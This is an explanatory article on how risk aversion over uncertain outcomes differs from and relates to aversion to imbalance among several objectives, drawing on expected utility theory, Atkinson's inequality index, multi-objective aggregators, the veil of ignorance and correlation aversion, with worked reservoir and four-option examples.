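# Risk aversion over uncertain outcomes and aversion to imbalance among several objectives

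## What are risk aversion and imbalance aversion?

Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Imbalance aversion means preferring an even spread over several objectives to an uneven one with the same total. An objective is anything a decision-maker tries to promote, such as safety, speed, the satisfaction of a bodily need, or the welfare of one person among several. Economists study risk aversion in the theory of choice under uncertainty and imbalance aversion in the measurement of inequality, where the objectives are usually people and the amounts are their incomes. Both fields usually represent the preference with a concave function, one whose graph bends downwards, so the two are easy to confuse.

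A table can show the difference between risk aversion and imbalance aversion. Suppose a reservoir manager cares about irrigation and fish stocks, scores both on a common scale, and does not know whether next year will be wet or dry.

| | Irrigation | Fish stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Wet year (probability 1/2) | 8 | 6 |
| Dry year (probability 1/2) | 2 | 4 |

Each row is a state, one way the uncertainty can turn out, and has a probability. Each column is an objective. A cell holds a return, the amount achieved on that objective in that state, and a row is a return vector. Risk is the variation within a column. Irrigation will get 8 or 2, and the manager cannot tell which. Imbalance is the variation within a row, as when irrigation gets 8 and the fish get 6 in a wet year. This plan is risky, mainly for irrigation, and only mildly unbalanced in either year. A plan that delivered 8 for irrigation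 and 2 for the fish regardless of the weather would have no risk but a lot of imbalance.

### Concavity and risk

A function u is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The square root and the logarithm are concave because each further unit of x adds less to u(x) than the one before. For a concave u, the average of u(x) is at most u of the average x, a result known as Jensen's inequality.

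Suppose a gamble on one objective pays 16 or 4 with equal odds, for an average of 10. The square roots of the two payoffs are 4 and 2, which average 3, while the square root of 10 is about 3.16. Rising from 10 to 16 adds about 0.84 to the square root, less than the 1.16 lost by falling from 10 to 4.

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, this gap implies a preference. The decision-maker assigns a number u(x) to every outcome x, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the largest sum. If u is concave, the decision-maker prefers the sure 10 to the gamble. If u is a straight line, the decision-maker is indifferent between the two and is called risk-neutral.

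The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that is as good as the gamble. For the square root it is 9, because √9 = 3, the gamble's expected utility. The risk premium is the average minus the certainty equivalent, here 1. It is the most the decision-maker would give up to remove the uncertainty. With u = ln x (the natural logarithm), the certainty equivalent drops to 8 and the premium rises to 2, so the logarithm represents stronger risk aversion.

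A measure of that strength has to depend on more than how sharply the graph bends. Multiplying u by 7 makes every bend seven times as large and changes no choice at all. The usual measure therefore divides the second derivative by the first:

r(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related such a local measure to the risk premium. The economist Kenneth Arrow worked on the same lines, hence the name Arrow–Pratt measure. The textbook chapter *Risk Aversion* gives a short derivation. Write m for the gamble's average, s² for its variance and CE for its certainty equivalent. Near m, expected utility is roughly u(m) + ½u″(m)s², and the utility of the certainty equivalent is roughly u(m) + u′(m)(CE − m). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

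m − CE ≈ ½ r(m) s²

In the example, the variance is 36. For the square root, r(x) = 1/(2x), which is 0.05 at x = 10, so the formula predicts a premium of 0.9. For the logarithm, r(x) = 1/x, which is 0.1 at x = 10, so it predicts 1.8. The true premiums were 1 and 2, so both predictions are 10% too low, because the formula is an approximation for small risks.

For both functions, r falls as x grows. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) reports Pratt's result that a falling r means a falling premium for any given gamble. Moving the same gamble, plus or minus 6, up to an average of 100 cuts the logarithmic premium from 2 to about 0.18. The relative risk aversion, x times r(x), is constant at ½ for the square root and 1 for the logarithm. A third function, u = −exp(−bx), has r(x) = b everywhere, so its premium for a fixed gamble is the same for rich and poor. The soft-min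 below is built from this function.

### From gambles to distributions

The pair (16, 4), read along a row, means that one objective gets 16 and the other gets 4, with certainty. The square-root calculation is the same, with equal weights in place of equal odds, but it now represents a dislike of imbalance.

*The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (Dalton, 1920) contains the basic test for such a dislike, an earlier version of which Dalton credited to Arthur Pigou. Transferring income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, provided the transfer is smaller than the gap between their incomes. The reduction is greatest when the transfer equals half the gap. Dalton objected to inequality because it causes economic loss. He compared it to uneven rainfall across the districts of a farming region, which reduces the total harvest.

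*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) states this Pigou–Dalton principle for return vectors in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a software agent on several reward signals at once. Moving an amount from the better-served objective to the worse-served one should raise the vector's score, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them. So (13, 7) should score higher than (16, 4), and (10, 10) should score higher than both. The principle only compares two vectors with the same total, so it applies even when nobody could carry out the transfer, such as turning irrigation water into fish point for point.

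The British economist Anthony Atkinson applied the tools for analysing risk to this problem in a 1970 article. *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017) describes how the parallel with choice under risk led him to the income that would give the same social welfare as the actual distribution if everybody had it. Applied to objectives, this is the equal equivalent, the return that would be as good as the actual return vector if every objective had it. It summarises a row in the way the certainty equivalent summarises a column. For (16, 4), it is 9 under the square root and 8 under the logarithm.

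Atkinson's index of inequality is then

1 − (equal equivalent / average)

which comes to 10 per cent and 20 per cent in the two cases. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, give its meaning: it is the share of the total that could vanish without loss of welfare if the rest were equally divided. Under the logarithm a total of 16, split 8 and 8, is as good as a total of 20 split 16 and 4.

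Atkinson also wanted the index to stay the same when all incomes grow in proportion. Aaberge and colleagues point out that this condition parallels constant relative risk aversion, and it leaves only one family of functions:

u(x) = x^(1−θ) / (1−θ), with ln x at θ = 1

The parameter θ is the degree of inequality aversion. At θ = ½, the function is a constant multiple of the square root. At θ = 2, the equal equivalent of (16, 4) falls to 6.4 and the index rises to 36 per cent.

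Dalton had proposed something similar fifty years earlier, but he compared amounts of welfare, whereas Atkinson compared amounts of income. With u = ln x, the shortfall of actual from potential welfare for incomes of (16, 4) is 9.7 per cent. Adding 1 to u changes no ranking but reduces this shortfall to 6.8 per cent, while Atkinson's index is 20 per cent in both cases. Schwartz and Winship explain in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality* that Dalton's ratio requires a welfare scale with a true zero, whereas Atkinson's index, for an additive welfare function, allows the scale's zero and unit to be chosen arbitrarily.

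Atkinson was not alone. Le Breton credits Serge-Christophe Kolm, in work of 1967 and 1969, with being the first to see that the same mathematics serves finance and welfare economics, and treats Atkinson's discovery as independent. The journal issue that carried Atkinson's article also carried one by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz on when one gamble is riskier than another. They used the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution to its ends and leaves the average where it was. Run backwards, that is an equalising transfer. Gajdos and Weymark set the two sets of results side by side. For two distributions F and G with the same average, these statements are equivalent:

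- every risk-averse maximiser of expected utility finds F at least as good as G;
- every inequality-averse planner who adds up a concave function of incomes finds F at least as good as G;
- a series of equalising transfers leads from G to F.

Often no such series exists in either direction. For example, (4, 4, 13) and (3, 9, 9) both total 21, but the first has the higher minimum and the second the higher product, so two people who both dislike imbalance can rank them in opposite orders. Schwartz and Winship checked how common this is in income data for twelve countries around 1950, using shares of national income to remove differences in wealth between countries. For 50 of the 66 pairs of countries, measures that penalize imbalance did not all agree on a ranking. A general dislike of spread therefore settles rather few cases, and the ranking in the others depends on the particular function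 used.

The theorem shows that the two aversions have the same form when each is applied to a single list of numbers, but it doesn't imply that one person should have both to the same degree. As Aaberge and colleagues note, u represents an agent's own preferences in the theory of risk and a planner's view of a distribution in the theory of inequality. A planner can care a great deal about the gap between two people but little about uncertainty in the total.

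Rows also differ from columns in their units and weights, although an example that uses only incomes doesn't show this. The entries of a column are amounts of one thing, so they share a unit, and their weights are probabilities. The entries of a row may be in different units, such as litres of water and numbers of fish, so somebody has to choose a common scale for them and a weight for each.

### The aggregators and what they assume

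An aggregator is a function that turns a return vector into one number. The table lists the main ones for returns x₁ to xₙ. Its last two columns show whether the ranking of sure return vectors stays the same when the unit or the zero point of a single objective changes.

| Aggregator | Formula | Value at (16, 4) | New unit for one objective | New zero for one objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ | 10 with weights of ½ | Survives only if its weight changes to match | Survives |
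| Log-sum | ln x₁ + … + ln xₙ | 4.16 | Survives | Can change |
| Nash product | x₁ × … × xₙ | 64 | Survives | Can change |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 8 | Survives | Can change |
| Minimum | smallest of x₁, …, xₙ | 4 | Can change | Can change |
| Soft-min | −(1/b) ln(exp(−bx₁) + … + exp(−bxₙ)) | just under 4 with b = 1 | Can change | Can change |
| Power mean | ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p)/n)^(1/p) | 9 at p = ½; 6.4 at p = −1 | Can change, except at p = 0 | Can change, except at p = 1 |

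The weighted sum has no imbalance aversion. Fan and colleagues make the standard complaint that, with equal weights, it ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4). Its weights are exchange rates between objectives, and they stay the same however badly one objective is doing.

The power mean includes several of the others as special cases. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, define it for strictly positive returns and for p from 1 down to minus infinity. It is the plain average at p = 1, the geometric mean (as a limit) at p = 0 and the minimum at minus infinity. Its value never rises as p falls. For (16, 4), it is 10 at p = 1, 9 at p = ½, 8 at p = 0, 6.4 at p = −1 and 4 at minus infinity. In Atkinson's notation p is 1 − θ, and the power mean is its own equal equivalent. According to Fan and colleagues, the power mean satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle for every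 p below 1, though the minimum needs a qualification once there are three objectives. Going from (4, 10, 16) to (4, 13, 13) leaves the minimum at 4, so the change counts as an improvement only if a further rule breaks ties by the next-lowest return.

The log-sum, the Nash product and the geometric mean are increasing functions of one another, so they rank sure return vectors identically. Their rankings can differ when there are several states to average over, as the scores of the four options below show.

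Changing an objective's unit or zero point can reverse a choice. Between (16, 4) and (9, 7), the Nash product slightly favors the first vector, 64 to 63. Halving the second objective's unit doubles its numbers, and the first vector still leads, 128 to 126. But counting the second objective from a threshold of 2 instead of 0 changes the vectors to (16, 2) and (9, 5), and the second wins, 45 to 32. The minimum, by contrast, can reverse when only a unit changes. It initially favors (9, 7), by 7 to 4. Measuring the first objective in a unit four times as large changes the vectors to (4, 4) and (2.25, 7), and the minimum then favors the first, 4 to 2.25.

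For the logarithmic family, then, much depends, ethically or practically, on where zero is set. As a return approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and no fixed gain on another objective can make up for it. Zero should therefore mean that the objective has failed completely. Dalton faced this problem with incomes. His logarithmic version counted only income above "bare subsistence", and he conceded that the subsistence line is hard to estimate. The logarithm is undefined for negative returns, and the Nash product can rank losses above gains, since (−3, −3) scores 9 and (2, 4) scores 8.

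The soft-min accepts negative returns, and adding a constant to every return raises it by that constant. It requires comparable scales, because a point on one objective has to mean the same as a point on another. Its parameter b, which sets how closely it follows the lowest return, depends on the unit of the returns. With b = 1, the equal equivalent of (80, 20) is 20.7, just above the lower return. If both returns are divided by 100 and b stays at 1, the equal equivalent of (0.8, 0.2) is 0.46, close to the plain average of 0.5. Scaling the returns down this way without adjusting b therefore removes nearly all of the imbalance aversion.

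The soft-min formula adds the exponentials without averaging them, so the score is always below the lowest return, by at most ln(n)/b. At (10, 10) with b = 1, the score is 9.31. Adding ln(n)/b to the score gives the equal equivalent.

### Four options

The worked example has two objectives on a common scale with a meaningful zero, and two equally likely states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
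| A | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| B | (9, 1) | (9, 1) |
| C | (9, 1) | (1, 9) |
| D | (9, 9) | (1, 1) |

Every option has an expected total of 10, so a decision-maker who cares only about the expected total has no reason to prefer one over another.

Option A has neither risk nor imbalance. Option B has imbalance but no risk, because the first objective is certain to get 9 and the second 1.

Under C, each objective faces a gamble between 9 and 1, but the total is 10 in both states. The imbalance is as large as in B in either state, and only its direction is uncertain. Each objective averages 5 across the states, so the averages alone show no imbalance. Whether to look only at the averages is the question of whether to average before or after aggregation.

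Option D is perfectly balanced in both states. Its risk lies in how well things go overall, with a total of 18 or 2.

In each state, B and C contain the same two numbers, possibly in a different order, so any aggregator that treats the objectives alike gives B and C the same value in that state. C and D both give each objective a gamble between 9 and 1 at equal odds, and differ only in whether the two objectives get 9 in the same state or in different states.

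## When do the two produce the same choices?

Risk aversion and imbalance aversion lead to the same choices when the score is an expected sum of one concave function of the returns. Let xᵢₛ be the return on objective i in state s, wᵢ the weight of that objective, pₛ the probability of that state, and f a concave function such as the logarithm. Adding over objectives within each state and then averaging over states gives

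Σₛ pₛ (Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢₛ)) = Σᵢ Σₛ wᵢ pₛ f(xᵢₛ)

On the right-hand side, each cell of the table contributes wᵢpₛ times f of its return. The weight and the probability enter only through their product, so a low return lowers the score in the same way whether it comes from a neglected objective or an unlucky state.

The score therefore stays the same if the rows and columns are swapped, with the old weights used as probabilities and the old probabilities as weights. Option B gives the first objective 9 and the second 1 in both states. After the swap, both objectives get 9 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, which is option D. An imbalance that is sure to occur and a perfectly balanced gamble therefore get the same score, whatever f is. The equivalence in Gajdos and Weymark concerned a single list of numbers, which could be a gamble or a distribution. The double sum extends it to a table that is both at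 once.

With equal weights and equal odds, each cell has a weight of one quarter, so rearranging the four returns does not change the score. B, C and D each contain two 9s and two 1s, so they must tie.

When the objectives have unequal weights, the probabilities in the counterpart gamble must match those weights. If the first objective has weight 0.7 and the second 0.3, the counterpart of B is a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of (9, 9) and a 30 per cent chance of (1, 1). D has even odds, so B now beats it under any increasing f. The swap also requires the same f for every objective. If f is a logarithm for irrigation and a square root for fish stocks, a return that moves from one column to the other is transformed by a different function.

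### Scoring the four options

Each entry below is an aggregator's average value over the two states, with b = 1 in the last two rows. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Log of the total | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 1.792 |
| Log-sum | 3.219 | 2.197 | 2.197 | 2.197 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Nash product | 25 | 9 | 9 | 41 |
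| Exponential sum, −(exp(−x₁) + exp(−x₂)) | −0.013 | −0.368 | −0.368 | −0.368 |
| Soft-min | 4.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.31 |

The log-sum has the additive form, so B, C and D tie. D scores 4.394 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, an average of 2.197.

The log of the total penalizes risk but not imbalance. Only D has an uncertain total, which is only as good as a sure 6. The expected geometric mean penalizes imbalance but not risk, so B and C fall to 3, while D ties with A even though D could turn out well or badly.

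D has the highest expected Nash product by a wide margin, because its two possible products, 81 and 1, average 41. A decision-maker who maximises the expected product will give up a sure 5 on both objectives, which has a product of 25, for an even chance of 9 or 1 on both.

The log-sum, the geometric mean and the Nash product rank all sure vectors the same way but differ on D. With two objectives, the log-sum is twice the logarithm of the geometric mean, and the Nash product is the square of the geometric mean. Applying an increasing function to a score never changes the order of sure vectors, but it can change the order of average scores.

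The soft-min and the exponential sum differ in the same way. The exponential sum is additive, so B, C and D tie. Reversing its sign, taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/b produces the soft-min, which ranks sure vectors in the same order but raises D to the level of A. Comparisons of sure vectors alone therefore cannot distinguish the two formulas.

### An inner function for balance and an outer one for risk

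All these scores have the form

E[h(g(x))]

where E is the average over states, g is an aggregator that fixes how much imbalance matters, and h is an increasing function that adds an attitude to risk. It helps to let g be the equal equivalent, so that g(9, 1) is 3 in the logarithmic family and g(5, 5) is 5. Then h is an ordinary utility function of one quantity, the overall level, and the Arrow–Pratt measure applies to it directly.

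In the next table, g is still the geometric mean and h varies. The last column gives the guaranteed return on both objectives that is as good as D.

| h(g) | Equivalent score | D is as good as a sure |
|---|---|---|
| g² | Nash product | 6.40 |
| g | Geometric mean | 5 |
| ln g | Log-sum | 3 |
| −1/g | | 1.8 |

In every row, A is worth 5 and B and C are worth 3. The choice of h can affect only options whose overall level differs between states, and D is the only such option among the four. Under C the result on each objective is uncertain, but g is 3 in both states, so the choice of h does not change C's worth.

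D is level with B only when h is the logarithm, the same function that g uses inside. This holds more generally. Let g be the equal equivalent for a function f with equal weights, so that f(g(x, y)) = ½f(x) + ½f(y). Now require that a sure (x, y) is always as good as an even gamble between (x, x) and (y, y), which is the swap from B to D for arbitrary returns:

h(g(x, y)) = ½h(x) + ½h(y)

If we write h(x) as k(f(x)), the requirement becomes that k at the midpoint of any two values of f equals the average of k at those values. A continuous function with that property is a straight line. So h equals f except for a change of unit and zero, and the score is again the double sum. Within this family of scores, only the additive form always lets us swap rows and columns.

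Economists ran into the same problem with bundles of goods. In 1974, according to *Bidimensional Risk Aversion* (Eeckhoudt, Pagani and Peluso, 2017), Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman noticed that differences in risk aversion are easy to confuse with differences in how readily people substitute one good for another. They therefore compared risk aversion only among people who rank sure bundles the same way. In the notation above, these people share the same g, and the person with the more concave h is more risk-averse.

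In an example from Eeckhoudt and colleagues, someone owns 100 units of one good and 5 of another and faces an even gamble between (101, 4.7) and (99, 5.3). To avoid the gamble, she would give up about 0.12 units of the first good if her utility is the geometric mean, 0.185 if it is the logarithm of the geometric mean, and 0.216 if it is −2 divided by the square root of the geometric mean. Their formula gives 0.06 if her utility is the product of the two quantities. All four utility functions lead to the same choices among sure bundles. The paper also shows that the outer function does not affect the approximate amount she would give up when the gamble trades one good for the other at the rate she would accept without risk. Her overall level then hardly changes between states, as in option C.

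### Value functions and utility functions

Decision analysts similarly distinguish value functions from utility functions. A value function measures how strongly someone prefers one sure outcome to another, while a utility function must also rank gambles. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Dyer and Sarin (1981) cite Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook for the idea of a utility function that takes value as its input, and use oranges to illustrate the difference between value and utility.

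Suppose someone is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so she is risk-averse by the Arrow–Pratt measure. Suppose also that going from none to three matters as much to her as going from three to eight. Then three oranges lie halfway between none and eight in value, and we can explain her indifference without assuming that she dislikes risk. Dyer and Sarin call her relatively risk-neutral.

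Their general result compares two curvatures. Let v be the value function, u the utility function, r(x) the Arrow–Pratt measure for u, and m(x) the same measure for v. If u is an outer function of v, and r_v is the Arrow–Pratt measure of that outer function, then

r(x) − m(x) = v′(x) r_v

Since v′ is positive, the outer function is concave exactly where r exceeds m, and linear where they are equal. When total value is the sum of v over several objectives, m measures imbalance aversion because it reflects how quickly further gains on one objective lose value. Relative risk neutrality, r = m, is then the case in which swapping rows and columns does not change the choice.

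On the scale of equal equivalents, the geometric mean is risk-neutral and the log-sum is risk-averse. On the value scale, with v = ln x₁ + ln x₂, the log-sum is risk-neutral and the geometric mean, which equals exp(v/2), is risk-seeking. Both descriptions are correct, so calling a score "risk-neutral" means little without naming the scale.

According to Dyer and Sarin, David Bell and Howard Raiffa had argued that a rational person's risk aversion relative to value should be constant. If so, the utility function can only be v, −exp(−kv) or exp(kv), with k positive. With the log-sum as v, every row of the table above has one of these forms. The product is exp(v), the geometric mean is exp(v/2), and −1/g is −exp(−v/2). The soft-min doesn't fit, because its m is b and its r is 0, and Dyer and Sarin show that r_v cannot be constant when m and r are different constants and m is nonzero.

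It is less clear how to measure v. Inferring it from choices between gambles makes v and u the same function by definition. Harsanyi thought this was right, while Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn objected that the axioms for strength of preference do not involve risk. Using willingness to pay adds money as another objective, and works only if total value is the sum of the value of the money and the value of the outcome. The remaining method is introspection, which no observed choice can confirm.

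*A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion* (Aumann, 2016) uses trade-offs among several goods to define risk aversion when the scale of outcomes is arbitrary. It opens with a person who prefers an office at 40°F to an even gamble between 30°F and 60°F. The gamble averages 45°F, but the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary, so it's unclear whether she is risk-averse. Aumann instead derives a scale from her choices among sure bundles of goods. If her preferences over each group of goods don't depend on the amounts of the others, then under further conditions, by a theorem of Gérard Debreu, her preferences among sure bundles can be represented by a sum of functions, one for each good. She is risk-averse if her utility is a concave function of that sum. If her sure choices follow the Nash product, the sum is the log-sum.

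Aumann concedes that independence is a strong assumption, since a Chinese meal today can change what somebody wants to eat tomorrow. But the assumption gives m a basis in choices that involve no risk, which introspection about oranges cannot do.

The additive form doesn't follow from plausible assumptions about gambles either. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, supposed that a person's attitude to gambles on one objective, with the other held fixed, is the same wherever the other is fixed, and the same the other way round. He proved that utility must then have the form

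u(x, y) = u₁(x) + u₂(y) + k u₁(x) u₂(y)

The score is additive when k = 0. The formula also covers the Nash product, since it reduces to xy − 1 when k = 1, u₁(x) = x − 1 and u₂(y) = y − 1. Keeney's assumption does not determine k, so the analyst has to find it by asking the decision-maker about particular outcomes.

The aggregators also differ on gambles over a single objective. If the second objective is fixed at 5 and the first is equally likely to be 9 or 1, the expected product is 25, the same as for A, but the expected geometric mean is 4.47, below A's 5. A decision-maker who uses the geometric mean is therefore indifferent between A and D but rejects this gamble, because either outcome leaves the objectives unequal.

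Dyer and Sarin point out that analysts sometimes get the utility function for each criterion from a different expert. If a hydrologist supplies the curve for irrigation and a biologist supplies the one for fish, the combined score reflects each expert's personal attitude to risk. Dyer and Sarin recommend handling risk separately, by asking the experts only for value functions and applying a single attitude to risk, agreed by the group or set by whoever is responsible for the decision.

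The separation also affects how to interpret a preference for D over C. Harsanyi, and later Keeney and Craig Kirkwood, attributed such a preference in a two-person group to a concern for equality. Dyer and Sarin reply that a group with no such concern could have the same preference if it liked risk. If that group maximised the expected square of the total, for example, it would value C at 100 and D at 164. It would also value both A and B at 100, so it would be indifferent between those two sure options, whereas a group concerned with equality would prefer one of them.

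### An approximation for small spreads

When returns are close together, the two aversions reduce to two numbers. Let a be the Arrow–Pratt measure of the function f inside g, and r that of h, both taken near the overall average. For each state s, let mₛ be the average return over the objectives and Vₛ the variance of the returns around it. Pratt's approximation, applied along the row, gives the equal equivalent:

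g ≈ mₛ − (a/2) Vₛ

The decision-maker now faces a gamble over these equal equivalents. Applying the approximation a second time, down the column, subtracts r/2 times their variance. The correction (a/2)Vₛ is already small, so to this order the variance of the equal equivalents is the variance of the state averages. The sure return on every objective that is as good as the whole table is therefore about

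average of all returns − (a/2) × average of Vₛ − (r/2) × variance of mₛ

The reservoir plan from the opening section gives (8, 6) in a wet year and (2, 4) in a dry one. The overall average is 5. The variance within each year is 1, and the variance of the yearly averages, 7 and 3, is 4.

| Score | a | r | Approximate worth | Exact worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.43 |
| Log of the total | 0 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.58 |
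| Geometric mean | 0.2 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.88 |
| Nash product | 0.2 | −0.2 | 5.3 | 5.29 |

This plan's main flaw is its risk, so the result depends mainly on r. Under the Nash product, the plan is worth more than a sure 5 on both objectives.

The product's r becomes more negative as the number of objectives grows. For n objectives, the product is the n-th power of the geometric mean, and r is −(n − 1)/x. With ten objectives, an even gamble between 9 on all and 1 on all is as good under the product as a sure 8.4 on all.

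When a = r, the two penalties add up to a/2 times the variance of all the cells, which is 1 + 4 = 5 here. Splitting the variance by columns instead of rows gives the same total. Irrigation has a variance of 9 and fish stocks 1, which average 5, and there is no imbalance between the two objectives because both average 5 over the two years. The whole penalty is therefore for risk when the variance is split by columns, whereas part of it is for imbalance when the variance is split by rows. When a and r differ, the penalty depends on the split, so it matters whether the decision-maker averages over states first.

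The formula is inaccurate for wide spreads. For the exponential sum with b = 1, both a and r are 1, and the formula gives option B a value of −3, which is below its lowest return. The exact value is 1.69. With b = 0.1, the formula gives 4.2, close to the exact 4.22.

### The veil of ignorance

If the objectives are people, there is a well-known argument that a should equal r. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, traces it to one paragraph by the economist William Vickrey in 1945 and two pages by John Harsanyi in 1953. To judge a distribution of income impartially, they proposed, imagine knowing all the incomes but not which of them will be yours, with an equal chance of landing in each position. A distribution x₁ to xₙ then becomes a gamble that pays each income with probability 1/n, and its expected utility is

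(1/n)(u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ))

For two people with incomes of 9 and 1, the observer faces an even chance of 9 or 1, which is what D would offer either of them. With u = ln x, both are as good as a sure 3. The argument turns imbalance into the risk of being the wrong person, so the observer's u, which describes an attitude to gambles, also fixes how much inequality matters. (Harsanyi's better-known theorem of 1955 reaches a sum of utilities without a veil.)

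Mongin finds several gaps in the argument. One is that ignorance does not imply equal odds without the old and much-criticised principle that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. John Rawls, who also used a veil of ignorance, refused to give the observer any probabilities. Mongin explores a middle course in which observers have probabilities but may disagree about them, and those who disagree give different weights to the people in the distribution.

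Vickrey's version also needs everybody to have the same attitude to risk. Prasanta Pattanaik objected that people's attitudes differ, and Mongin sees no reason why they shouldn't. An observer with a logarithmic u finds incomes of 9 and 1 as good as 3 each, and one with a square-root u finds them as good as 4 each. A risk-neutral observer finds them as good as 5 each, so the inequality doesn't matter to her. How bad inequality is then depends on how the observer feels about gambling, which is odd. Mongin adds that an observer who applies her own tastes to everyone's position doesn't become impartial merely by forgetting which position is hers.

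In Harsanyi's later version, the observer takes on both the income and the tastes of the person whose place she occupies. The result no longer depends on her own taste for risk, but all observers must agree on how one person's situation, with that person's tastes, compares with another's. Mongin argues that Harsanyi never justified this agreement, and that without it each observer has a separate formula.

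Another response keeps the veil but changes the rule for choosing behind it. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) uses the example of a risky job at a start-up, with a 20 per cent chance of a utility of 1, 50 per cent of 4, 29 per cent of 6 and 1 per cent of 7. The same numbers describe a policy that gives those shares of the population those utilities. The job's expected utility and the policy's average utility are both 4.01, slightly higher than a guaranteed utility of 4 or a utility of 4 for everyone.

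Buchak allows people to give less weight to benefits that arrive only in the better states. In her example, a person starts with the guaranteed 1 and multiplies each further gain by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. The extra 3, which has probability 0.8, is multiplied by 0.64, and so on, for a total of 3.10. The sure 4 is now preferred, and so is the equal society. For incomes of 9 and 1, with utility equal to income, the rule gives 1 + ¼ × 8 = 3, the same as with the logarithm. The two aversions still match because Buchak derives the attitude to distributions from the attitude to gambles, but neither requires a concave utility function.

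All these versions assume that attitudes to distributions should be based on attitudes to gambles, which one can doubt. Someone who loses a gamble at least had a chance of winning, but in a fixed distribution the person with 1 gets nothing from someone else having 9. A planner could reasonably regard this inequality as worse than an equal amount of risk, or as less bad if, for instance, everyone with a low return still has enough.

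People seem to treat the two differently in their stated choices. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), 79 per cent of participants were averse to risk in their own lives, 87 per cent were averse to inequality in society, and 73 per cent were more averse to the inequality than to the risk. Excluding gambles that involved death, the median aversion on the study's scale was 2.2 for personal risk and 6.1 for societal inequality. These results don't refute Vickrey or Harsanyi, whose argument concerns how an impartial person ought to judge, but they make it unsafe to use a measure of people's risk aversion as a measure of their inequality aversion.

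The veil of ignorance helps little when the objectives are not people, because it relies on imagining an equal chance of being each person affected. For a reservoir manager, a (aversion to imbalance) has to come from trade-offs between irrigation and fish stocks when the weather is known. r (risk aversion) has to come from choices between plans under which irrigation and fish stocks always do equally well as each other, but how well they do depends on the weather.

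## What changes when shocks to the objectives are correlated?

Options C and D give each objective the same even chance of 9 or 1 and differ only in how the two results are correlated. Someone who judged each objective by its own prospects alone would have no reason to prefer either option, but all the non-additive aggregators above rank one over the other.

Correlation aversion is the preference for C: when each objective's own odds are fixed, a correlation-averse person prefers that the objectives not all do well or all do badly together. The opposite preference is called correlation loving. Scott Richard introduced the idea to economics in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* (1975) as a type of risk aversion that exists only when utility has several arguments.

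*Increasing Generalized Correlation* (Epstein and Tanny, 1980) defines an increase in correlation between two objectives as a shift of probability. A high and a low level are chosen for each objective, which gives four possible outcomes. The shift takes probability e from each of the two mixed outcomes and adds e to the outcome where both are high and e to the outcome where both are low. Each objective is still high with the same probability as before. A decision-maker is correlation-averse if such shifts lower expected utility, correlation-loving if they raise it, and correlation-neutral if they leave it unchanged. Going from C to D is such a shift with e = ½.

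### The cross-derivative test

Let the first objective be at x or x + k and the second at y or y + m, with k and m positive. The shift changes expected utility by e times

[u(x + k, y + m) − u(x, y + m)] − [u(x + k, y) − u(x, y)]

The first bracket is the benefit of gaining k on the first objective when the second is high, and the other bracket is the benefit of the same gain when the second is low. Correlation aversion therefore means that a gain on one objective is worth less when the other is high.

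The cross-derivative u₁₂ measures how the value of a little more of the first objective changes as the second rises. Integrating u₁₂ over the rectangle with these four corners gives the expression above. If u₁₂ is zero or negative everywhere, the integral cannot be positive, so no shift raises expected utility. Conversely, if u₁₂ is continuous and positive at some point, it is positive throughout a small enough rectangle around that point, and a shift between the corners of that rectangle raises expected utility. So a decision-maker never gains from more correlation exactly when u₁₂ ≤ 0 everywhere.

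| Utility | u₁₂ | Attitude to correlation |
|---|---|---|
| f(x + y), with f concave | f″(x + y), zero or negative | Averse |
| Log-sum | 0 | Neutral |
| Geometric mean, √(xy) | 1 / (4√(xy)) | Loving |
| Nash product, xy | 1 | Loving |
| Soft-min | b × s₁ × s₂ | Loving |
| −1/√(xy) | −1 / (4(xy)^(3/2)) | Averse |

In the soft-min row, s₁ and s₂ are each exponential's share of the sum of the two, so both are positive. The minimum has no derivative at its kink, but the four-corner expression still works and is never negative. This is because raising the lower objective helps only until it reaches the other one, and a higher level of the other objective never reduces the room it has to rise.

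Epstein and Tanny prove that utility is correlation-neutral only if it has the additive form a(x) + b(y), which is why B, C and D tied under the log-sum and the exponential sum. The test also gives a meaning to the constant k in Keeney's formula, u₁(x) + u₂(y) + k u₁(x)u₂(y), which his assumption about gambles on single objectives left open. The formula's cross-derivative is k times the slopes of u₁ and u₂, which are both positive. An analyst can therefore find the sign of k by asking whether the decision-maker prefers C or D.

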